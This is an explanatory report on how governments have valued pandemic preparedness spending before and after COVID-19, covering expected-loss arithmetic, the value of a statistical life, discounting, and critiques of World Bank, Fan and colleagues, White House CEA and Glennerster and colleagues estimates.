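# Government economic appraisals of pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

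## How a government puts a value on preparing for a pandemic

Pandemic preparedness means spending before an outbreak on preventing, detecting and being ready to respond to pandemics. This includes spending on disease surveillance, laboratories, stockpiles and spare vaccine manufacturing capacity. Official documents call the field "pandemic prevention, preparedness and response". An economic appraisal of preparedness estimates whether the benefits of that spending exceed its cost. Before 2020, economists and official bodies had estimated the expected cost of pandemics at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but governments spent little to reduce it. After COVID-19, the World Bank, expert panels of the G20 group of large economies and several national reviews reexamined the question. This record is also relevant to how governments might appraise catastrophic risk from artificial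 intelligence, for which there is far less historical data.

The arithmetic of an appraisal is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about the few numbers that go into it.

### The steps of an appraisal

An appraiser lists possible pandemics, from mild ones to something worse than the influenza of 1918, and gives each a yearly probability and a monetary loss. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected annual loss. The appraiser then estimates what share of that loss a particular programme would avert. Because the averted losses lie in the future, the appraiser discounts them to today's value, does the same for the programme's costs, and subtracts the costs from the averted losses to get the net present value (NPV).

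The probability of a severe pandemic is hard to estimate because such pandemics are so rare that a record long enough to contain several goes back to before antibiotics. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses a method from Marani and colleagues that estimates how often epidemics occur separately from how large they are. It bases the ratio of small epidemics to large ones on epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have usable records of deaths and duration. It bases the frequency of epidemics of any size on only the latest 20 years of the data, seven of which (35%) had one. Multiplying that 35% by the chance that an epidemic is at least as deadly as COVID-19, roughly one in 37 on the paper's fitted curve, gives an annual probability of a little under 1% for an epidemic that deadly.

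That 1% is an exceedance probability, the chance that a pandemic at least as severe as a stated level begins in a given year. Its inverse is the return time, here 105 years. The term misleads people into thinking that the next such pandemic is due in 105 years, but at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in the next thirty years is about 26%. Modellers also disagree about the 1%. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite a forecast by Madhav and colleagues that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 will occur at least once every 50 years. That change alone roughly doubles the annual probability.

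To estimate the losses from a pandemic, an appraiser has to express deaths in money. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of one expected death avoided, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $130 to cut their own risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $1.3 million to avoid one expected death. Glennerster and colleagues use $1.3 million as the world average; the equivalent for the United States is $7.2 million, since VSL rises with income. Their estimate depends heavily on the VSL, because deaths make up 73% of the baseline expected annual loss of $712 billion. Lost output makes up 16% and lost schooling 11%.

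Discounting reduces the value of future costs and benefits at a fixed yearly rate. At 4%, a dollar of loss averted thirty years from now counts as 31 cents today, and at 2% it counts as 55 cents. The estimated value of preparedness is sensitive to the rate because much of the cost comes now, while the benefit comes at an unknown date, possibly decades away.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. Each year there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion, and no other kind of pandemic exists. The expected annual loss is then $100 billion. A programme costs $50 billion to set up and $2 billion a year to run, and it averts a tenth of the loss, which is $10 billion a year on average. If nothing changes from year to year and the programme runs for ever, a constant yearly sum is worth that sum divided by the discount rate, so:

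NPV = (loss averted per year − running cost per year) ÷ discount rate − set-up cost

At a 4% discount rate that is (10 − 2) ÷ 0.04 − 50, or $150 billion.

The programme's benefits total $250 billion and its costs $100 billion, so its return on investment, expressed as a ratio, is 2.5 to 1. Some documents instead give return on investment as a yearly percentage. The same programme yields $8 billion a year, after running costs, on an initial investment of $50 billion, which is a return of 16% a year.

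| Change to the example | Expected annual loss ($bn) | Benefits, present value ($bn) | Costs, present value ($bn) | NPV ($bn) | Benefits per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 | 100 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Yearly chance falls to 0.5% | 50 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Loss rises to $20 trillion | 200 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 5 |
| Programme averts 4% of the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
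| Programme averts 2% of the loss | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0.5 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 100 | 500 | 150 | 350 | 3.3 |
| Discount rate of 6% | 100 | 167 | 83 | 83 | 2 |
| Programme costs twice as much | 100 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Add a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss | 200 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 5 |

The estimated benefit is the product of the probability of a pandemic, the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the programme averts, so halving any one of them halves the benefit. The share averted deserves more attention than it usually gets. With the expected loss fixed at $100 billion a year, this programme breaks even if it averts 4% of the loss and wastes money if it averts less. The benefit is also an average over many decades, and in about nine out of ten of them the pandemic does not occur and the government has paid for a programme that averts no losses.

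The last row of the table adds a catastrophe ten times rarer and ten times worse, which doubles the expected annual loss. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the expected loss. In this row, the programme is assumed to avert a tenth of the larger disaster too. If it averts none of the larger disaster, the expected loss still doubles but the NPV stays at $150 billion.

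Real models behave in much the same way. Glennerster and colleagues cap the severity of any pandemic at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, which is more than fifty times the yearly death rate of COVID-19. When they lift the cap, their expected annual loss rises from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Almost all of the increase comes from deaths, because deaths in their model rise in proportion to severity, while lost output only about triples when a pandemic is ten times as deadly. Cutting the discount rate from 4% to 2% has an even larger effect, raising the total to $2.1 trillion. The discount rate matters because they assume income per head grows by 1.6% a year, and the value of lives and output with it, and they report the constant yearly sum equivalent to that rising stream of losses. Without this conversion, the expected loss for 2021, their base year, is about $427 billion.

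### Loss estimates, costings and cost-benefit analyses

Large dollar figures about pandemics come from three kinds of document, and it is easy to take one for another.

A loss estimate gives only the expected annual loss. In 2018, Fan, Jamison and Summers put that loss at about $500 billion for pandemic influenza. Such a figure does not by itself justify spending on preparedness, because there may be no way to avert much of the loss at a reasonable price.

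A costing of needs lists the capacities that a country, or the world, ought to have, prices each one and adds up the prices. The total is the financing need, and the unfunded part is the financing gap. Gopinath (2022), in *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, a blog post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), urged governments to close a $23.4 billion gap at the ACT Accelerator, an international scheme for COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines. That gap concerned the response to a pandemic already under way, but it is the same type of figure. It measures how much more money is needed to pay for the listed items, not whether they are worth their price.

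A full cost-benefit analysis needs estimates of the expected loss, the cost of the spending, and how much loss the spending would avert compared with what would happen anyway. The last is the hardest to estimate. Glennerster and colleagues do this for a vaccine production programme that costs $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year, and pays for enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. They compare it with a scenario in which governments rush to build vaccine factories only after the pandemic has begun. The programme's net present value is $735 billion, but its gain over waiting, which is the more relevant figure for the decision, is smaller, at more than $500 billion. They estimate that the next significant pandemic carries an expected loss of $8.4 trillion in present value, so the programme's gain over waiting, net of its cost, is about 6% of that loss.

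A programme's return should be calculated from the loss it averts, not the whole expected loss. In the invented example, the programme costs $4 billion a year when the set-up cost is spread over time at 4%, and the expected annual loss is $100 billion. The programme averts only a tenth of that loss, or $10 billion a year, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 2.5 to 1. Dividing the whole loss by the cost, an easy mistake, would give 25 to 1.

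### What COVID-19 cost

Appraisals made since 2020 rely on COVID-19 for their assumptions about the effects of a severe pandemic, and its toll is known only from estimates.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives the most recent count of deaths, 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 20.6 to 23.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number that earlier trends would predict, so they include people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care. Reported COVID-19 deaths totaled only 7.0 million. An earlier WHO figure of 14.9 million, published in PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), still circulates but covers only 2020 and 2021. At the high end, Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite 27 million by December 2023.

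Lost output is the shortfall of world production against pre-pandemic forecasts, and the IMF's estimates of it have varied widely. In January 2021 the IMF put it at $22 trillion over 2020–2025, as DW reported. By July the estimate was $15 trillion, over a window one year shorter, according to Derhally (2021), in *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan use Gopinath's figure of $13.8 trillion through 2024, though it was a projection with three years still to run. Fortune (2024) quoted the IMF's managing director giving a much lower figure of around $3.3 trillion for the output loss since 2020. That can hardly be a running total on the same basis, because the IMF had estimated in October 2023 that output in 2023 alone was about $3.6 trillion below the old projections.

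The estimate for lost schooling is the least certain of the three. Economists estimate how much less today's pupils will earn over their lives, assuming that missed schooling lowers wages about as much as extra schooling normally raises them. The World Bank (2021), with two United Nations agencies, put the loss at $17 trillion in present value, up from an estimate of $10 trillion in 2020. UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) raised it to $21 trillion six months later. These revisions affect an appraisal less than their size suggests. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used the $10 trillion figure, and using $17 trillion instead would add about 8% to their expected annual loss.

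At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $1.3 million, 22.1 million deaths come to about $29 trillion, twice the IMF's estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output. WHO estimates that nearly two thirds of those who died were 65 or older, so an appraiser who counted years of life instead of lives would reach a lower total.

### Where people disagree

Many economists and official panels think preparedness costs little compared with the expected loss from a pandemic. They argue that the spending would still be worthwhile even if the inputs to the calculation were wrong by a wide margin. Sceptics reply that the official figures overstate both the losses and the returns. Other critics say that an annual average understates the worst cases. They would say that a society facing a 1% chance each year of losing $10 trillion should be willing to pay more than the expected loss of $100 billion a year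 to remove that risk. Economists use the term "certainty equivalent" for the sure loss that would be as bad as the gamble.

The disagreement is partly about how large the loss from pandemics is, which depends mostly on how often severe pandemics occur and what value is put on a death. It is also about how much of that loss spending would prevent. Past pandemics are a poor guide to this because no one can observe the same pandemic both with and without the programme. How much weight to give the worst cases is partly a factual question about how likely they are and partly a judgement about how much risk a society should bear.

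The failure before 2020 may have been in the appraisals or in the budgets. If the estimates were roughly right and finance ministries disregarded them, better estimates would have changed little, but if the estimates were weak, ministries had some reason not to use them.

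## Estimates of pandemic losses before 2020

Between 2005 and 2019, estimates of the expected annual global loss from pandemics ranged from about $30 billion to $570 billion. Most of the difference comes from whether they counted the value of the lives lost or only the lost income. Even the low estimates were several times the annual cost of the preparedness programmes proposed by the bodies that produced them.

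### Lost income

The first estimates appeared in 2005 and 2006, when H5N1 bird flu was spreading through poultry in Asia and Europe and had begun to kill people. Economists estimated how much a pandemic would shrink the economy, but mostly didn't consider how likely one was.

In a 2006 study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko modelled how four pandemic scenarios would affect the world economy. In each, illness and death shrink the workforce, business costs rise, consumers avoid activities that expose them to infection, and investors pull back from the worst-hit countries. The mild scenario had 1.4 million deaths and cost about $330 billion, or 0.8% of world output. The "ultra" scenario, with a death rate toward the top of the estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic, had 142 million deaths and cost $4.4 trillion. *The Inclusive Cost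 of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016) puts that loss at over 12% of world income, with some developing countries losing more than half of theirs.

Andrew Burns and two colleagues at the World Bank published a similar exercise in 2006 and revised it in 2008. In their severe scenario, a pandemic kills 71 million people, about 1% of the world's population, and cuts world output by 4.8%, or $3 trillion. About 60% of the loss comes from people's efforts to avoid infection, and the rest comes from sickness and death.

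The US Congressional Budget Office estimated a pandemic's effect on the US economy alone in December 2005 and updated its work in July 2006. In its severe scenario, about 2 million Americans died and output fell by 4% to 5% over the following year, roughly as much as in an ordinary recession. In its mild scenario, about 100,000 people died and output fell by 1% to 1.5%.

These estimates give the loss from a single pandemic, so a finance ministry needs an annual probability to compare them with a yearly budget. They also count a death as little more than the loss of a worker. In the World Bank's severe scenario, the $3 trillion loss is about $42,000 per death, even though it includes all the disruption to the living. Glennerster and colleagues later used a global value of a statistical life of $1.3 million, which would put the loss from the same deaths at $92 trillion.

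### The World Bank's rates of return

The World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012) assumed that a severe pandemic would cost $3 trillion and happen once in a hundred years, for an expected loss of $30 billion a year. It also considered a milder pandemic that would cost $600 billion and happen once in 40 years, for an expected loss of $15 billion a year. It treated the two as alternatives and did not add them together. Smaller outbreaks added to these losses. Six diseases that pass from animals to people, including SARS and bird flu, had cost at least $80 billion between 1997 and 2009, or $6.7 billion a year, although none of those outbreaks became a pandemic.

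The World Bank compared pandemic losses with the cost of bringing veterinary and public health services in 139 low- and middle-income countries up to international standards for detecting and controlling animal diseases that can infect people. It started from national plans and assessments, which called for an average of $4.38 a year per unit of livestock in low-income countries and $6.65 in middle-income ones. Those sums also covered many diseases that never infect people. The Bank assumed that diseases that do would account for 25% to 40% of the spending in low-income countries and 15% to 30% in middle-income countries. Multiplying by about 1.8 billion livestock units gives $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. The Bank acknowledged that these shares affected the total more than any other assumption and that it knew least about them. It also assumed that rich countries already met the standards,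 and it left out wildlife services because it had too little data.

The report's summary compares spending of $3.4 billion with an expected benefit of $30 billion, a ratio of nearly 9 to 1. But the benefit is that large only if the programme prevents every severe pandemic. The ratio is 4.4 to 1 if it prevents half of them and 1.8 to 1 if it prevents a fifth. The Bank argued more persuasively that the programme would pay for itself if it stopped one severe pandemic in eight, or one mild pandemic in four.

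The Bank also gave its results as yearly percentage returns, and these look enormous. They run from 14%, if the programme costs $3.4 billion and prevents a fifth of mild pandemics, to 123%, if it costs $1.9 billion and prevents every severe one. The percentage appears to be the discount rate at which the programme's benefits would exactly equal its costs. The Bank assumed that costs and benefits both grow by 2% a year and that no benefits arrive before year 5. If spending begins in year 1, benefits lag costs by four years, and the rate of return r solves a short equation:

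((1 + r) ÷ 1.02)⁴ = yearly benefit ÷ yearly cost

If the programme halves the losses from severe pandemics and smaller outbreaks, the benefit is half of $36.7 billion, or about $18.4 billion, which is 5.4 times the upper cost of $3.4 billion. The fourth root of 5.4 is about 1.52, and r comes to 55%, close to the Bank's published 57%. (For the mild case, the Bank used a yearly probability of 3% in this calculation, though its text has 2.5%.) The percentages are so high because the programme needs only four years of spending before the expected benefits begin.

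The weak point is the assumed share of pandemics prevented. The Bank called it plausible that better systems would detect and control half of incipient pandemics, but it did not derive that figure from experience. It conceded that it had no rigorous evidence on how much sooner human and animal health services identify a new disease when they work together. Its examples of success mostly concern familiar diseases. In Jaipur, for instance, vaccinating and sterilising dogs reduced human rabies cases to zero, but that result is little guide to the odds of stopping a new influenza virus.

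The Ebola epidemic in West Africa prompted another official estimate. In January 2016 the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, which the US National Academy of Medicine hosted for WHO and the World Bank, published *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security*. The Commission estimated the economic loss from pandemics at about $6 trillion over the century, or $60 billion a year, and recommended spending an additional $4.5 billion a year. National health systems would receive up to $3.4 billion of this, which matched the World Bank's upper estimate, and most of the rest would fund research on vaccines, drugs and tests. This spending would break even if it averted 7.5% of the expected loss.

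### Adding the value of lives

Fan and colleagues took their estimates of lost income from the earlier studies and added the value of the lives lost. They measured a pandemic's severity in deaths per 10,000 people. With the 2015 world population, one death per 10,000 meant 735,000 deaths. They called a pandemic "moderately severe" if it killed fewer than 10 people per 10,000 and "severe" if it killed 10 or more, which is over 7 million people.

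The estimate for moderately severe pandemics is based on history. Six influenza pandemics since 1700 have killed between 3 and 8 people per 10,000, which is about two a century, or a yearly probability of 2%. The estimate uses an average severity of 2.5 deaths per 10,000, lower than in any of those six. The expected toll is 2% of 2.5, or 0.05 deaths per 10,000 people a year, which is about 37,000 deaths a year worldwide.

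History offers only one severe influenza pandemic in that period, the one of 1918, which killed 20 to 50 million people, or 110 to 270 per 10,000. One event is too few to estimate a probability, so Fan and colleagues turned to AIR Worldwide, a company that models catastrophes for insurers. The full model was not public. From the information that was available for the United States, they fitted a curve of exceedance probabilities:

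r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−(1 + 1/(1 − f))

Here r(s) is the chance that a pandemic killing at least s of every 10,000 Americans occurs in a given year. The average severity implied by the curve is 1/m, and lower values of f make the tail fatter. Their fit gave m = 1.8 and f = −2, which reduces the formula to (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3). Because poorer countries suffer more, a pandemic that kills 4 of every 10,000 Americans corresponds to about 10 deaths per 10,000 people worldwide, the lower edge of the severe band. At s = 4 the formula gives 22.6^(−4/3), or 0.016, which is the 1.6% yearly probability of a severe pandemic, with a return time of 63 years.

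The shape of the curve matters more than any other choice in the model. The authors compared it with an exponential curve, r(s) = e^(−0.57s), whose tail is neither fat nor thin. They calibrated the exponential curve so that severe pandemics contributed the same amount to expected severity under both curves.

| US deaths per 10,000 | Approximate deaths worldwide | Return time, fat-tailed curve | Return time, exponential curve |
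|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 7 million | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 (a modern repeat of 1918) | 21 to 33 million | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 | Perhaps 100 million | 875 years | 27 million years |

The fat-tailed and exponential curves give similar estimates for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic but differ elsewhere. AIR estimated a return time of 1,000 years for the most extreme of these pandemics, which fits the fat-tailed curve well and makes the exponential curve implausible. The exponential curve also overestimates the frequency of smaller pandemics, implying that one kills over 7 million people every ten years.

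Severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected cost of deaths in the model because they are almost as likely as moderately severe ones but kill an average of 58 people per 10,000 instead of 2.5. They contribute 0.93 of the 0.98 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year, or about 680,000 of the 720,000 total expected deaths a year. The paper compares this total with deaths from tuberculosis, which killed 0.98 million people in 2011. Tuberculosis kills a similar number every year, whereas most years have no influenza pandemic.

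The fat tail also means that much of the estimate comes from events more severe than any in the data. On the fitted curve, about half of the expected deaths from severe pandemics come from those that kill more than 30 per 10,000 Americans, which are worse than AIR's once-in-a-thousand-years case. The curve also has no upper limit, so about a tenth of the expected deaths from severe pandemics are impossible because they exceed the entire population. A larger error makes the estimate too low. The paper's figure for how much severe pandemics add to expected severity is the sum of r(s) from s = 4 upward, which omits the first 4 deaths per 10,000 in each pandemic. Including them raises the US figure from 0.18 per 10,000 to about 0.26. Correcting both errors would give roughly 900,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, still within the paper's range of 430,000 to 1 million.

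### From deaths to dollars

Fan and colleagues valued a one-in-10,000 risk of dying as a share of annual income per head: 1.6% in high-income countries, 1.3% in upper-middle-income countries, 1.0% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, where average income was $41,000, this came to $656, equivalent to a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $6.6 million. In low-income countries, where average income was $780, the equivalent VSL was about $55,000.

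The expected death rate in high-income countries is 0.2 per 10,000 people a year, because under the model's assumptions pandemics kill a much smaller share of people there than in poor countries. Multiplying 0.2 by 1.6% gives 0.32% of income, or $173 billion a year out of a combined income of $54 trillion. The published figure is $180 billion. The difference comes from rounding and from an age adjustment that gives more weight to the deaths of young people, who made up much of the toll in 1918. The same calculation for all four income groups gives $459 billion, compared with a published world total of $490 billion.

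Because the value assigned to a death rises with income, the cost figures are a poor guide to where people would die. High-income countries have 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths, about 4%, but 37% of the cost. Low-income countries have 120,000 expected deaths and $7 billion of the cost.

The study then added lost income. It assumed that a moderately severe pandemic costs 1% of world income and a severe one 4%, and reported expected losses of $16 billion and $64 billion a year, or $80 billion in all. The $64 billion figure is inconsistent with the 4% assumption, because a 1.6% chance of losing 4% of $80 trillion is $51 billion. A figure of $64 billion requires a 5% loss. Correcting this changes the final result by only about 2%. Lost income and deaths together come to $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of world income, with a range of 0.4% to 1.0% based on judgement rather than a statistical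 test. The study noted that estimates of the cost of global warming ran from 0.2% to 2% of income and had attracted far more political attention.

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) gives a lower total of about $500 billion, or 0.6% of world income, and describes it as including both deaths and lost income. However, the percentages in its table are the same as those the 2016 paper gave for deaths alone. The $500 billion is most likely the $490 billion for deaths, rounded, with the $80 billion of lost income left out. Fan and colleagues' chapter in *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health policy, supports this reading because its headline figure is $490 billion for deaths alone.

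Fan and colleagues found that valuing all deaths equally, regardless of age, changed their estimate by only about 5%. Assumptions about how often pandemics strike and how many people they kill mattered much more. Their chapter mentions a separate model, with similar methods but different assumptions, that gave substantially fewer expected deaths. They did not estimate how much of the loss any programme would avert, and wrote only that it was their "sense" that the benefits of further investment would substantially exceed the costs.

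Still, the case for spending more does not depend on a precise figure. Against an expected loss of $570 billion a year, the Commission's $4.5 billion programme would break even if it averted less than 1% of the loss. If the true loss were a fifth as large, it would need to avert about 4%. A sceptic who accepts even a rough version of the estimate must argue that the programme would avert almost none of the loss, or that much of the benefit would come without it.

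### The White House report of September 2019

The last major estimate before COVID-19 came from the US Council of Economic Advisers. Its *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* (2019) puts the cost of a single influenza pandemic to the United States at between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion.

The Council, a White House body that advises the president, built four scenarios by combining two levels of contagiousness with two levels of severity, all taken from published epidemic models. In these scenarios, 20% or 30% of Americans fall ill and between 54,000 and 538,000 die. The Council then added up medical bills, missed workdays and the value of the lives lost. It valued each life using a value of a statistical life (VSL) that ranged from $5.3 million for people aged 65 and over to $12.3 million for those aged 18 to 49.

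| Scenario | US deaths | Medical costs and lost work ($bn) | Total cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contagiousness, low severity | 54,000 | 55 | 413 |
| High contagiousness, low severity | 86,000 | 85 | 650 |
| Low contagiousness, high severity | 336,000 | 159 | 2,400 |
| High contagiousness, high severity | 538,000 | 250 | 3,786 |

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average loss of $1.81 trillion across four influenza pandemic scenarios, with deaths making up more than 90% of it. It set the yearly probability of a pandemic at 4% because the world had seen four influenza pandemics in a hundred years. Multiplying the two gives an expected annual loss of about $72 billion for the United States alone.

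That calculation gives each scenario the same weight, which implies a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least 336,000 Americans. On Fan and colleagues' curve, the annual chance of one that deadly is under 0.5%. But the Council's scenarios don't include a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. The most severe scenario kills about 17 Americans in every 10,000, while the 1918 pandemic killed 675,000, or more than 60 in every 10,000.

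The Council focused mainly on vaccines. Manufacturers grew most influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which took about 24 weeks. Egg-based vaccine would therefore arrive in week 24 if scientists identified the virus at the start of the pandemic, or in week 16 if they identified it eight weeks earlier, the Council's "early discovery" case. New infections peaked in week 12 in the high-contagiousness scenarios and week 20 in the low-contagiousness ones. The Council then modelled a technology that would take eight weeks. It assumed that 80% of Americans would accept vaccination and that clinics could give 30 million doses a week.

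| When scientists identify the virus | Contagiousness | Infections with no vaccine (millions) | With 24-week production | With 8-week production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low | 127 | 108 | 67 |
| Early | High | 188 | 188 | 108 |
| Late | Low | 127 | 127 | 75 |
| Late | High | 188 | 188 | 159 |

Egg-based vaccine makes almost no difference in three of the four cases because it arrives too late. A more effective vaccine that arrived just as late would also be of little use.

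A vaccine that was ready on the first day of an average pandemic would be worth $730 billion, or $953 billion if it were also 30% more effective. Each week of delay during the first 12 weeks would cost about $41 billion. Given a 4% chance of a pandemic each year, the expected value of the $730 billion benefit is $29 billion a year, or about $90 per American, which is more than four times the price of a dose of egg-based vaccine.

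These figures somewhat overstate the value of faster production. Having vaccine on the first day requires both early discovery and eight-week manufacturing. With late discovery, the vaccine would arrive in week 8, and its value would fall to roughly $400 billion on the Council's weekly figures. The $730 billion is also measured against having no vaccine, although existing technology already prevents about 19 million infections in one of the four cases. The Council estimated the benefits of faster methods but not the cost of rebuilding the industry around them.

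The White House released the report with an executive order, according to BioCentury's *Trump administration to modernize flu vaccines via government buying power* (2019). President Trump signed *Executive Order 13887* on 19 September 2019. It made faster vaccine production a national policy and created a task force under the secretaries of defense and health, with 120 days to write a five-year plan. It required agencies to estimate the cost of expanding the newer kinds of manufacturing, but it provided no new money and made implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations". The plan was due on 17 January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in China. The resulting strategy covered ten years instead of five because, according to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, influenza vaccines are slow, complex and expensive to develop and license.

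### What the estimates left out

| Estimate | Who commissioned or published it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office (2005–2006) | US Congress's budget office | Lost US output in one pandemic | About 1% to 5% of a year's output |
| McKibbin and Sidorenko (2006) | Lowy Institute | Lost world output in one pandemic | $330 billion to $4.4 trillion |
| Burns and colleagues (2006, revised 2008) | World Bank | Lost world output in one severe pandemic | $3 trillion |
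| World Bank (2012) | World Bank | Expected lost output from severe pandemics | $30 billion a year |
| Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework (2016) | US National Academy of Medicine, for WHO and the World Bank | Expected lost output | $60 billion a year |
| Fan and colleagues (2016) | Academic authors, with part funding from the Gates Foundation | Expected lost income and value of deaths | $570 billion a year |
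| Fan and colleagues (2018) | The same authors, in WHO's *Bulletin* | Described as income and deaths, apparently deaths alone | About $500 billion a year |
| Council of Economic Advisers (2019) | White House | Medical costs, lost work and value of deaths in one US pandemic | $413 billion to $3.79 trillion |

The global estimates of expected lost income are fairly close, at $30 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion a year. They share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The World Bank took its $3 trillion figure from Burns and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues drew on the same study and on McKibbin and Sidorenko for their income losses. If the early models were wrong about how economies respond to a pandemic, the later estimates are wrong for the same reason.

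These models cover only influenza pandemics. The one partial exception is the World Bank's estimate of $6.7 billion a year for smaller outbreaks of other diseases. In their chapter, Fan and colleagues cite a personal communication suggesting that most other known pathogens might add about 50% to the risk from influenza. That would raise the expected loss considerably, but the larger problem was that the modellers based their idea of a pandemic on influenza. In the Council's model, pandemics end within 27 or 42 weeks, and manufacturers already know how to make the vaccine. COVID-19 lasted for years and was caused by a coronavirus, a type of virus for which no licensed human vaccine existed.

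None of the estimates put a value on lost schooling or included long government-ordered shutdowns. The early income models allowed for people avoiding infection, which accounted for most of the loss estimated by Burns and colleagues, but they assumed a disruption of about a year. Fan and colleagues left out the burden of fear and of non-fatal illness because economists had no accepted values for them. The Council of Economic Advisers recognised that healthy people might stay away from work in a severe pandemic and that the cost could be substantial, but left it out because it found few reliable estimates. Its worst scenario, with over half a million American deaths, therefore includes only $250 billion in medical costs and lost work, a little over 1% of a year's US output. In 2006 the Congressional Budget Office had allowed for some avoidance and put the lost output in its own severe scenario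 at about four times that share.

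## Estimates of pandemic losses since COVID-19

Glennerster and colleagues produced the best-known estimate since COVID-19, an expected annual loss from pandemics of $712 billion. This is a quarter higher than the $570 billion that Fan and colleagues estimated in 2016, although Glennerster and colleagues expect only a third as many deaths a year. All of the apparent increase comes from how they convert a growing stream of future losses into one yearly sum. A rival model, also published since COVID-19, predicts about ten times as many deaths as theirs.

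### The chance of a severe epidemic

Glennerster and colleagues measure severity in deaths per thousand people per year. They take their severity curve from Marani and colleagues, who fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events, to their record of epidemics since 1600. Together with the recent frequency of epidemics, the curve gives the yearly chance of an epidemic of severity i or worse:

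P(i) = 0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

The 0.35 is the share of the last 20 years in the data that had an epidemic. The 0.38 is the chance that an epidemic kills at least 0.001 people per thousand, or about 8,000 people today. The 0.0113 sets the scale of the curve, and the 1.41 sets how fat its tail is. This tail is very fat, since an epidemic ten times as deadly as another severe one is only about five times rarer. Any value of 1 or more makes the average infinite unless the worst case is limited, so the modeller has to choose a limit, and the average depends on that choice.

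Their cap is 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the 1918 flu and the assumption that it killed 100 million people over three years. Marani and colleagues had used 32 million deaths for the same pandemic, or 5.7 per thousand a year. With today's population, an epidemic at the cap would kill about 140 million people in a year, and the curve implies a return time of roughly 1,800 years. The model counts any worse epidemic as exactly this size, so about a third of its expected deaths come from epidemics at the cap.

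The curve excludes COVID-19 because the data from Marani and colleagues end before it. The paper acknowledges that the 20 years used to estimate the frequency of epidemics were also unusually quiet by historical standards. Adding 2020, 2021 and 2022 as epidemic years would raise that frequency from 35% to 43% and the expected loss by about a quarter.

The paper's often-repeated result that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes once in 105 years depends on which death count is used. The paper assigns COVID-19 a severity of 0.32 deaths per thousand people a year, or about 2.5 million deaths a year, which is close to the official count of reported deaths. But the same table lists 21.3 million deaths over three years, or 0.9 per thousand a year, and an epidemic that deadly has a return time of about 215 years on the fitted curve. "Once in 105 years" is therefore a poor summary of the model, although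 the inconsistency barely changes the expected loss, which is summed over the whole curve wherever COVID-19 falls on it.

### From deaths to $712 billion

The paper does not report expected deaths, but they can be calculated from its parameters. Averaging severity over the curve up to the cap gives 0.031 deaths per thousand people a year, or roughly 240,000 deaths worldwide. Working backwards from the published mortality loss gives the same figure. At $1.3 million per death, the loss is about $311 billion in the first year. Epidemics at least as severe as COVID-19, as measured in the paper, account for about 86% of the expected deaths.

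For lost output, Glennerster and colleagues looked for past outbreaks with credible estimates of both deaths and economic damage. They found five: the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. A line through the five points, with both scales logarithmic, gives:

output loss, as a percentage of world GDP per year = 2.09 × i^0.46

The formula fits the large pandemics badly. For COVID-19 it predicts a loss of 1.2% of world output a year, against an estimated 3.6%, and for the 1918 flu it predicts 4.7%, against an estimated 2.0%. The paper calls the fit remarkably good, with an R² of 0.92, but five points spread over five orders of magnitude will produce a high R² even if the line misses the largest ones by a wide margin. Because the formula depends on deaths alone, it can't account for the change since 1918, when people accepted far more deaths and far less economic disruption than they did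 during COVID-19.

If future pandemics bring shutdowns like those of 2020, output losses could be around three times what the formula gives for a pandemic of that severity. Tripling output and schooling losses for all pandemics, which is more than the evidence supports for the deadliest ones, would add about $390 billion to the $712 billion estimate.

Glennerster and colleagues calculate schooling losses from lost output, so their schooling estimate adds no independent information about an epidemic's severity. They divide the World Bank's $10 trillion estimate of losses from missed schooling during COVID-19 by the IMF's $13.8 trillion estimate of lost output, and assume that every epidemic costs 72 cents in future earnings for each dollar of lost output. This assumption would fit an epidemic that spared children if governments still closed schools out of fear, but not one in which schools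 stayed open.

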